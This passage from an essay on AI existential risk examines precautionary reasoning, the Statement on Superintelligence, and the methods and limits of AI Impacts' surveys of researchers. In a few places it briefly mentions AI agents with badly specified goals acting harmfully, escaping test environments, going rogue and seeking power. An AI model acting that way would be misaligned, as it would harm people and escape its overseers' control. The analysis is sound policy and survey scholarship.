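Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. But he gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, and thought it would be a mistake to wait for a mature field before acting, because the field might take decades to form and the AI could arrive first. He also argued that critics won't look for the flaw in an idea until enough people take it seriously, and that anyone who ignores ideas until there is a consensus behind them will always be late to the important ones.

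Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise suggest that even a mature field might not produce experts on this question. Finance has many thousands of well-trained stock pickers, but they haven't made share prices predictable. A large field of AI forecasters could do valuable work by finding bad arguments and testing the parts of the question that can be tested, but it would still have no feedback on extinction.

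### What the sceptics would base policy on

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments need reasons they can explain to the people they govern. A bettor can ignore someone's odds on the Kentucky Derby, but a company is entitled to ask why a government has forbidden it to release a model openly. If the answer is a probability that nobody can justify, they think the government has no right to impose the restriction. They also doubt that politicians understand such numbers. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

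They still want governments to act, and favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. According to oliviahelens's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, it also recommends resilience and warns that drastic measures could make things worse. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, notes that they oppose only safety laws they see as overly aggressive, not laws about deepfakes or lost jobs.

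Some of their opponents accept these policies for other reasons. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their picture of AI "deeply wrong" but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. Kapoor and colleagues likewise found substantial agreement on policy priorities between people with opposite long-run expectations.

The agreement doesn't extend to restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. He was happy to support policies that help if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help if it is high too. His objection is a good one, because a prediction that restrictions will backfire is also about an unprecedented future and needs as much justification as a prediction of doom.

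Narayanan and Kapoor have another answer that doesn't depend on any forecast. They hold that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof, so a government should leave developers alone until someone justifies a high estimate of the risk. Someone living near a risky experiment might say the experimenters should bear that burden, and this disagreement is about politics and ethics.

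## The view that a credible warning is enough to act on

Someone who lives beside a risky experiment can reasonably ask the experimenters to stop without believing that it will go wrong, as long as she thinks the chance is too high given what she could lose. People who take this view of AI think governments should take precautions once someone has given a credible warning of irreversible harm, even if nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is.

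### Believing a warning and acting on it

A person's confidence in a claim should depend on the evidence for it, but what she does about it should also depend on what she would lose if she were wrong. A homeowner buys fire insurance even though she correctly believes that her house almost certainly won't burn down this year.

A legislator can suspend judgment about a claim, as Hardwig and Huemer advise when experts are divided, but she can't avoid choosing whether to act. If she waits for the experts to agree, the companies carry on in the meantime, and that has consequences too.

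Hinton uses his 10 percent figure as a reason to act. Constantin quotes his answer to Huang in October 2026, in which he compared AI to a bus and said that if someone told you it had a 10 percent chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus." In Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), he adds that he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious, and that we don't know how serious. Huang may be right that the figure isn't scientific, but a passenger with good reason to think the risk is too high doesn't need an accurate figure.

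The comparison makes the choice look easier than it is, because the passenger can usually catch the next bus. If this bus were his only way to a hospital, and he had a 20 percent chance of dying if he didn't get there, he should get on even if every crash is fatal. He is also deciding only for himself, while a government that halts AI decides for everyone, including people waiting for a medicine that AI might help discover.

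### How high the probability has to be

A simple rule is to act when the probability of a loss, *p*, multiplied by its size, *L*, is greater than the cost of acting, *C*. This is the same as acting when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

Suppose the next bus comes in half an hour, and the passenger considers a crash as bad as a thousand such waits. He should wait if the chance of a crash is above 0.1 percent. Boarding has an expected loss of 100 waits if the chance is 10 percent and 10 waits if it is 1 percent, so in both cases he should wait for the next bus. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the expected loss is only a tenth of a wait, and he should get on.

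The same calculation works for AI, though nobody knows the real costs. In this table, a catastrophe has a loss of 100, the costs are invented, and each precaution removes the whole risk:

| Precaution | Cost | Threshold | Worth it at 10%? | At 1%? | At 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety tests | 0.005 | 0.005% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A delay of a few years | 0.5 | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
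| A halt lasting decades | 5 | 5% | Yes | No | No |

People have defended all three of these probabilities. The highest is at the low end of Hinton's range. The lowest comes from Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on the podcast Doom Debates, Ball put the chance that AI would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* rebroadcasts the debate with an introduction by another host, who can't see any argument bringing his own estimate below 1 percent. The host also reports that Ball later said he made up the figure on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously.

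Hinton's figure is also a guess, and it differs from Ball's by a factor of a thousand. An outsider who can't choose between them can take a weighted average. If she thinks Ball is nine times as likely to be right as Hinton, her average is about 1 percent, which according to the table justifies a delay but not a long halt.

A precaution that removes only part of the risk has a higher threshold. If a long halt removed 40 percent of the risk, the threshold would rise from 5 percent to 12.5 percent, and the halt would no longer be justified at Hinton's lower figure. A halt in one country might remove much less of the risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence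 Research Institute, which Soares heads, and they propose a worldwide halt that might last decades. They call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, but their case would be much harder to make at 1 percent.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some defenders of precaution want to avoid the dispute over numbers by shifting the burden of proof to those who say superintelligence can be developed safely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, released the Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories, who include Hinton, Bengio and tens of thousands of others, want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public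 strongly supports it.

Under this rule, disagreement among experts has the opposite of its usual effect. An outsider weighing testimony has reason to lower her estimate of the risk because LeCun dissents. Under the Statement his dissent changes nothing, because there is no consensus on safety as long as people like Hinton and Bengio remain worried. To create one, LeCun's side would have to persuade all but a handful of the worried experts.

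The Statement doesn't specify what share of experts would be a consensus, or which experts count. If a consensus required 95 percent of a field of 3,000, 151 dissenters could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely. The experts would also have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, which is partly a prediction about companies and governments.

Some supporters are more specific about what would satisfy them. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI expert who signed, said at an event with Senator Bernie Sanders that two things were missing: scientific evidence and a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to a transcript in the newsletter Pekingnology. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work. These conditions are better than a count of opinions because outsiders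 could see at least part of the record themselves.

Tegmark would leave certification to independent experts with no money at stake. In the debate with Ball, he proposed a regulator, like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that would require companies to show that a powerful system would stay under control. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said anyone who wants to build a reactor must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. His proposal sets a weaker requirement than the Statement, since the FDA can approve a drug while some pharmacologists still object.

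Ball replied that regulators don't normally ask anyone to prove a negative. A plane maker doesn't have to prove that its plane will never crash, but it must show that parts such as the turbines meet technical standards. Reactor engineers can work from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence. If nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, no panel can certify that it is below one in 10,000. The blogger thezvi signed the Statement, but in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would accept a risk that was very low but not zero.

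Ball also thinks that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. Under a prohibition, only an approved group could do that, and it would have a monopoly. A defender of the prohibition can answer that researchers should practise on weaker systems first. If labs went several years without an agent escaping its test environment, they would have the start of the record that Scher and colleagues want.

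Ball also worries that the certifiers would stray beyond safety. He said it wouldn't worry him much if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he wouldn't support such a law. But he expects a real panel to include people with other interests, such as union representatives, who might block a useful model because it displaced jobs.

### What makes a warning credible

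If a credible warning is enough, anyone with the right credentials might be able to demand action. A field of several thousand people will almost always contain someone willing to predict disaster, so defenders of this view need a minimum standard for warnings. A reasonable standard would require the person giving the warning to explain how the harm could happen, offer an argument that has survived informed criticism, and cite at least one observation that supports it.

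The warning that people could lose control of AI meets this standard fairly well. Its mechanism is that an agent with a badly specified goal pursues it in a harmful way, and a more capable agent is harder to stop. The attack on Hugging Face is a supporting observation. It is less clear whether the warning has survived criticism. LeCun and Huang have attacked the step from today's agents to an AI that seizes power, and neither side has persuaded the other. Claims about machines that don't exist yet are also hard to refute, so surviving criticism is an easier test for them than for most scientific claims.

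Warnings of extinction meet this standard less well. Ball said he hadn't seen persuasive evidence of how extinction would mechanically happen. He accepts that AI might contribute to catastrophic cyberattacks or a pandemic, and that lawsuits afterwards can't deal with losses of that size.

A warning that meets the standard deserves investigation and precautions that impose little burden, like those in the first row of the table. It can't justify burdensome ones by itself, partly because credible warnings can conflict. Ball's nightmare is a state in which a few people control the technology and most others have little power over their lives, and he thinks licensing AI would make that substantially more likely. Like Tegmark's warning, his describes a mechanism and a harm that might be permanent. A government that acted on every credible warning would have to restrict AI because of Tegmark's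 and leave it alone because of Ball's. To choose between them, it would still have to compare the probabilities of the two dangers.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

As the possible loss grows, the threshold *C*/*L* shrinks. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so even a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected loss of 8,000 lives. If we also count a million billion people who might be born in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance has an expected loss of a million lives. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

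Defenders of precaution can answer that 10 percent is a very different case. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already take strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. That answer is good for Hinton's figure, and probably for 1 percent, but Ball's figure is a thousand times lower than Hinton's. The reactor rule that Tegmark cites allows a 0.01 percent chance of a meltdown each year. Someone who accepted Ball's figure could say that AI already meets that rule, although a limit for one reactor is surely too loose when everyone's life is at stake.

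The minimum standard also rules out the mugger, who offers no mechanism and no supporting observation. Besides, anyone can invent equally tiny chances on the other side, for example that a halt would leave us without the one AI that could have stopped a deadly pandemic. With no evidence for either story, neither is a reason to act. This reply is weaker against a danger with some evidence behind it and a probability of perhaps one in 100,000, and there is no obvious probability below which a defender of the view could stop worrying.

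### The price of waiting

A halt would itself do some harm. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It would leave existing models in use but forbid new training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many calculations, so the ban would begin well short of superintelligence, much as Ball fears. Even a milder slowdown has opponents. According to an opinion piece in Financial Express, a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026 accuses leading AI companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, because their subscribers would get less for their money.

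A halt could also replace one irreversible danger with another. Suppose it cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 4 but created a 3 percent chance of a permanent tyranny that was just as bad. The total risk would fall by only 3 points, which is less than the 5 points of harm the table assigns to a halt. If the risk from AI had been only 1 percent, the halt would do more harm than good even if it had no other drawbacks.

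*AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan* (Ticong, 2025) reports Jensen Huang's argument that AI becomes safer as it becomes stronger, which implies that waiting could make AI less safe. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed breaches involving their models between July and September 2026, which is some evidence against his argument.

Defenders reply that a government can end a delay, but nobody can reverse a takeover. Tegmark accepts that people made cars safer by learning from crashes and then adding seat belts and speed limits. He thinks this approach stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake would be unacceptable, which is why nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb. He would rather have superintelligence safely in 20 years than dangerously in three, and use controllable AI tools until then. This is a strong argument for a short delay but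 a weaker one for a long delay, because the deaths of people waiting for a treatment are also irreversible, and a group with a monopoly on advanced AI might refuse to give it up.

### False alarms and frightened people

Warnings that seem to come to nothing make people less willing to listen to the next one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Thezvi didn't sign it, but he was glad at the time that it existed. He now thinks that was a mistake, because people have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. One of his readers commented that the public is exhausted after two decades of hearing that everything is about to end the world.

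A warning of a 10 percent chance of disaster will usually look like a false alarm, even when the probability is correct. If scientists gave ten such warnings about unrelated dangers and were right about the probability every time, there would be a 35 percent chance that none of the disasters happened. Defenders of acting on warnings can reply that we keep smoke alarms even though burnt toast sets them off. But people who hear too many false alarms take the battery out, so scientists have a reason to make some of their warnings specific enough to check.

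In Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, Hinton predicts an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl by the end of 2026 or in 2027, such as an attack that causes a massive power cut or paralyses the financial system for a week. If nothing like this happens by the end of 2027, people will be right to trust his forecasts less, though they will have learned little about the chance of extinction.

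Huang thinks the warnings do harm whether or not they prove false. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang* reports him saying that respected people with a "doomer narrative" have done "a lot of damage". In Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), he also questions whether frightening the public is useful.

Fear is a harm, and defenders of precaution should count it. If a warning has no support, the fear it causes does only harm, and Huang is right. But a doctor doesn't hide a 10 percent risk from a patient because the news will upset him, and a scientist with a well-supported warning about AI has the same reason to speak. Huang's claim that the warnings do damage also needs evidence, such as cases where they led people to turn down AI that would have helped them.

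Hinton could compromise with Huang by describing the danger without giving a number. A legislator would then have to supply her own figure to justify anything much more expensive than safety tests.

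## What surveys of AI researchers asked and found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked thousands of AI researchers about the risk from AI in four surveys between 2016 and 2024. Claims that AI researchers see a 5 or 10 percent chance of human extinction are usually based on these surveys.

### Four surveys in eight years

Katja Grace, who leads the series, and her colleagues ran the first survey in 2016 among people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth of those contacted responded, 352 people. The team asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely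 good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst effect was 5 percent.

In the summer of 2022 the team again surveyed researchers from the same two conferences and got 738 responses. This time they also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version of the question gave the cause as "future AI advances", and the median answer was 5 percent. Another gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median answer was 10 percent. Only 149 people answered the first version and 162 the second.

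The 2023 survey was much larger. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they added three more conferences and a journal and heard from 2,778 researchers, out of about 20,000 they had written to. They also wrote a third version of the extinction question, with a deadline. Everyone got the old question about HLMI and, at random, one of the three versions about extinction:

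| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

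The average answer to the version in the top row was 16.2 percent.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes it in detail. The team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied. Removing those invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. On the version of the question about "future AI advances", the median answer was 10 percent and the average was 18.3 percent. The 1,489 answers across the three versions averaged 18.2 percent. SMARTmania reports the same results in round numbers.

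The respondents answered more than 18 months before the results came out in September 2026, so their answers were not a reaction to that month's warnings or to any of that year's incidents with rogue agents.

| Survey | Replies | Share of those invited | Median for extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
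|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | (no such question) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers now clearly expect advanced AI sooner than they used to, and the largest shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their level of worry has changed less consistently. Between those two surveys, one taken before the launch of ChatGPT and one after, the average probability they gave to an "extremely bad" effect fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent.

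### Why the average is so much higher than the median

The latest survey's average of 18 percent is nearly twice its median, and in 2023 the average on the same question was more than three times the median. The commentator Hanania explains the gap with figures in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* In December 2024, a quarter of the respondents put the probability at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more, with some at 100 percent.

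Ten invented answers with roughly this spread are 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 10, 15, 25, 40 and 75 percent. Their median is 10 and their average is 18.2. If the most worried person changed her answer from 75 to 25, the average would fall to 13.2 and the median would stay at 10. Because probabilities can't go below zero, no low answer can pull the average down as far as her 75 pulls it up.

The published figures show roughly how much of the real average comes from the most worried quarter of respondents. The other three quarters, from least to most worried, must have averaged 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 10 to 25 percent. For the overall average to be 18.3 percent, the most worried quarter must have averaged between about 37 and 62 percent. Their answers make up at least half of the total, so a newspaper that quotes only the average is mostly reporting what they think.

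The median better describes a researcher in the middle of the field, but like the average, it doesn't show how much researchers disagree. A quarter of the field answered 1 percent or less and another quarter answered 25 percent or more, so neither figure represents a consensus.

### When a change of wording moves the answer

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The most striking one in this series comes from 2023, when AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

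Those answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was wider in 2016 and 2022, and it was 56 years in the latest survey.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they mention two differences between the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them more cautious. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

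*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, offers a different explanation. It says that full automation of labor also requires companies to put the machines to work. But the instructions for both questions told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway.

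Even for a single event, the format of the question affected the answers. AI Impacts gave half the respondents a set of years and asked how likely HLMI was by each. It gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. In 2023, the first group estimated that a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 34 years away, and the second group estimated 17 years. The single date quoted as the experts' forecast combines the two groups' answers.

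Answers to the extinction questions look more consistent, since the medians were all 5 or 10 percent. But losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet it had the higher median in both 2022 and 2023. The 2023 difference is smaller than it looks. Of those asked about loss of control, 51 percent gave at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent of those asked the general question, and chance alone could produce that gap. The higher medians may also arise because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

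AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, describes a more worrying result from outside the series. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A drop of that size would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

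Grace replies that someone who believes in a chance that small and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many people answered 10 or 50 percent, which can hardly mean "almost never". This seems to answer the suggestion that people rounded up, but it is less convincing against the suggestion that they have no firm number in mind and are influenced by the survey form. She also says that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated the finding, and that the lower answers are not necessarily more accurate.

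When a survey question doesn't mention extinction, AI researchers rarely bring it up. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" It concludes that existential risk is not the main worry for most of them. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry most about something she sees every week. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86 percent of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list.

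### The people who didn't answer

In 2023, 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted for its survey did not take part, and in 2024 about 90 percent did not. If the people who skip a survey differ from those who answer it, the results have non-response bias, which a larger sample doesn't remove. Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in a forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and a reader objected that many AI researchers don't seem very worried and may never have opened the survey.

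In principle, nonresponse could bias the result greatly. Of the 15 percent who took part, 47 percent gave a chance of at least 10 percent on the general wording, which is 7 percent of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 7 percent, if none of the others would have given an answer that high, to 92 percent, if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the people who didn't take part.

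AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, paid respondents $50, and sent reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have known in advance that there would be questions about extinction. About 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the last page, and on average, 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped had been among the least worried, the median estimate would still have been 5 percent.

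These figures show that respondents didn't quit the survey because of the questions about extinction. Grace infers that few people declined to take it because they expected such questions. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because someone halfway through a short survey that pays $50 on completion has more reason to put up with a question he finds silly than someone deciding whether to open an email.

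The team also tested whether people worried about AI had skewed the results. It looked separately at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, assuming that fear of AI was unlikely to have led them to take the survey. Their median was also 5 percent, which makes it very unlikely that activists produced the headline figure. But this doesn't show that dismissive researchers took part as often as the rest, because someone who has thought very little about a subject may also find it too foolish to answer questions about.

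Comparing people who answered with people who didn't helps a little more in checking for bias. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People whose first degree was from Asia took part at 84 percent of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation reduced the survey's estimates of those risks. The team can only compare traits it can look up, such as university and gender, and not the opinions of people who have never stated them.

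Grace knows of a few people who refused to take the survey because of their opinions. In 2024 the team included a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only twelve replied, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. One objected to advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other to long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace suggests that such people might make up 10 percent of non-respondents, but doubts there are that many.

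The 2023 figures allow a rough check on how much this would matter. On the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 percent. If a tenth of the non-respondents had refused because they thought the risk was negligible, and the rest had resembled the respondents, that share would fall to 53 percent and the median would still be 5 percent. The median would fall below 5 percent if 16 percent of the non-respondents had refused for that reason. Two out of twelve is 17 percent, but twelve people are too few to support a conclusion.

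Surveys by other teams also provide a partial check. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues got 524 responses from authors at the same two conferences that AI Impacts had started with. The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" effect of HLMI was 2 percent. That is lower than the 5 percent AI Impacts found, but too high for a field that considers the idea absurd.

### What the questions take for granted

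Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in early 2024 that he had turned down the AI Impacts survey because many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear an existential catastrophe.

He has a point about some of them. The question about long-run effects requires respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. A researcher who thinks there is only an even chance of that, and a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad effect if it is built, believes the overall risk from HLMI is 2.5 percent. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can't answer honestly. However, the three extinction questions don't include this assumption, and their medians were just as high or higher, so the assumption probably didn't produce the 5 percent median.

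Grace concedes a different defect in the extinction questions, which combine extinction with "disempowerment", so nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. She thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, because some people wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. Headlines that report a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone therefore misstate what researchers said. The questions also aren't limited to cases where AI rebels, so a respondent could give 10 percent while thinking mainly of dictators or engineered viruses. When AI Impacts asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

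Grace's FAQ doesn't mention Dietterich, but she answers two complaints close to his. The first is that the survey dwells on extinction. She replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the word first appeared. The second is that nobody has a technical basis for the guesses the survey asks for. She replies that many people have claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried, and a survey can show that this is false even if the guesses are poor. She adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because hurrying a technology along requires assumptions about its dangers, just as regulating it does.

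Grace's first reply succeeds because a survey is the right way to find out whether researchers are worried. Her second shows why a legislator might want researchers' guesses, but it doesn't show that those guesses are accurate. She herself calls them rough estimates, and says they are a better reason to study the problem urgently than to act on the exact numbers.

Neither reply fully answers Dietterich's objection. A questionnaire can lead people toward an answer even if it annoys almost none of them. A researcher could test whether this one does by having critics like Dietterich write half of the questions and giving each half to a random group.

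### Round numbers and first thoughts

People who estimate an unfamiliar probability tend to choose a round number, such as 1, 5, 10 or 50 percent. As a result, a small shift of opinion can make the median jump from 5 to 10 percent, or back, if many people give each of those answers and few choose a number in between.

That probably explains most of why the median on the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024. With the three versions combined, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10 percent rose from about 47 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2024. This is a little too large to be sampling error, but it is a rise of only four or five percentage points, so it would be very misleading to say that researchers doubled their estimate of the risk. The response rate also fell by a third, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

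Many respondents also gave their first thoughts. The survey took about 15 minutes, and only about a tenth of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The option at the other end of the scale was "I can't remember thinking about this."

Respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. This helps Grace answer the charge of bias, but it also means the figure may owe little to the researchers' expertise. "Five percent" may simply be how an educated person says that something is unlikely but can't be ruled out. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so more thought at least didn't remove the concern.

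### What the answers are good evidence for

The series shows that worry about AI extends beyond a few famous scientists and people who have resigned. In 2023, about 1,200 published researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Those who didn't answer could only have added to that number. The claim that real AI researchers dismiss the idea is therefore mistaken.

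Many researchers who worry also seem not to be pessimists. In the same survey, 68 percent thought HLMI was more likely to have good effects than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The researchers were not endorsing popular fears either. When AI Impacts asked how much people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55 percent said to a large extent or almost entirely.

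The answers are much weaker evidence that the risk really is 5 or 10 percent. They would be strong evidence if researchers rarely gave such figures for negligible risks, but nobody knows whether they do. The same researchers gave two dates for nearly the same event that were 69 years apart, which suggests that their numbers about the distant future are unreliable. Someone who began at 0.01 percent should probably raise her estimate after seeing that so many informed people disagree with her, while someone who began at 10 percent has learned that others share her estimate.

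The surveys are no more useful to someone who wants reassurance. A quarter of the researchers chose 1 percent or less in 2024, but the other three quarters chose a higher figure, so the first group doesn't represent the field.

### Whether researchers want to slow down

Researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe don't show what they want done about it. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 39 percent faster progress. They were much less divided about AI safety research, which 70 percent thought society should prioritize more, up from 49 percent in 2016.

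A newer survey seems to show a change. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The publication Cybernews probably ran this survey. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October and that almost 40 percent wanted to slow development. Both figures could be right if enough of the others wanted to stop it altogether.

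The respondents had all published or contributed to papers on AI, including unreviewed preprints. About 30 percent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. But 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 percent expected it to be bad. More than a fifth held the unusual view that artificial general intelligence already exists, and 6 percent thought the same of superintelligence. Cybernews defined artificial general intelligence as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

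With 103 answers, the margin of error would be nearly 10 points either way even if Cybernews had drawn the names at random. A result just above one half could easily come from a field in which 45 percent agree. People who fill in an online survey about AI a week or two after OpenAI paused its training may also differ from those who don't.

Comparing this result with the 35 percent from 2023 also can't measure a change in opinion. AI Impacts asked which speed would make researchers most hopeful, assuming that every project in the world changed speed together. A researcher could answer "slower" and still oppose a law that slowed only the companies in her own country. The fourth AI Impacts survey can't show what researchers want now either, because its respondents answered in December 2024. To find out whether the events of 2026 changed their minds, someone would have to ask the same kind of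 sample the old questions again.

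## Whose opinion counts as expert opinion on AI risk

AI Impacts counted people as experts if they had published at one of six leading AI venues. Other projects have asked people who work full-time on threats to humanity's survival, or skilled forecasters with no training in AI, and the typical answer depends heavily on the group:

| Who answered | When | What they gave a probability for | Median |
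|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Authors of machine learning papers | December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", no deadline | 10% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

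Part of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since disempowerment is easier to imagine than extinction, and part may come from the dates. But the bottom two groups answered the same question in the same months, and their medians still differ by a factor of eight. The number someone attributes to "the experts" therefore depends largely on which group they choose to quote.

### What AI researchers know about the arguments

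Perhaps many AI researchers are relaxed about the risk because they have never studied the case for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, of whom 111 replied. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

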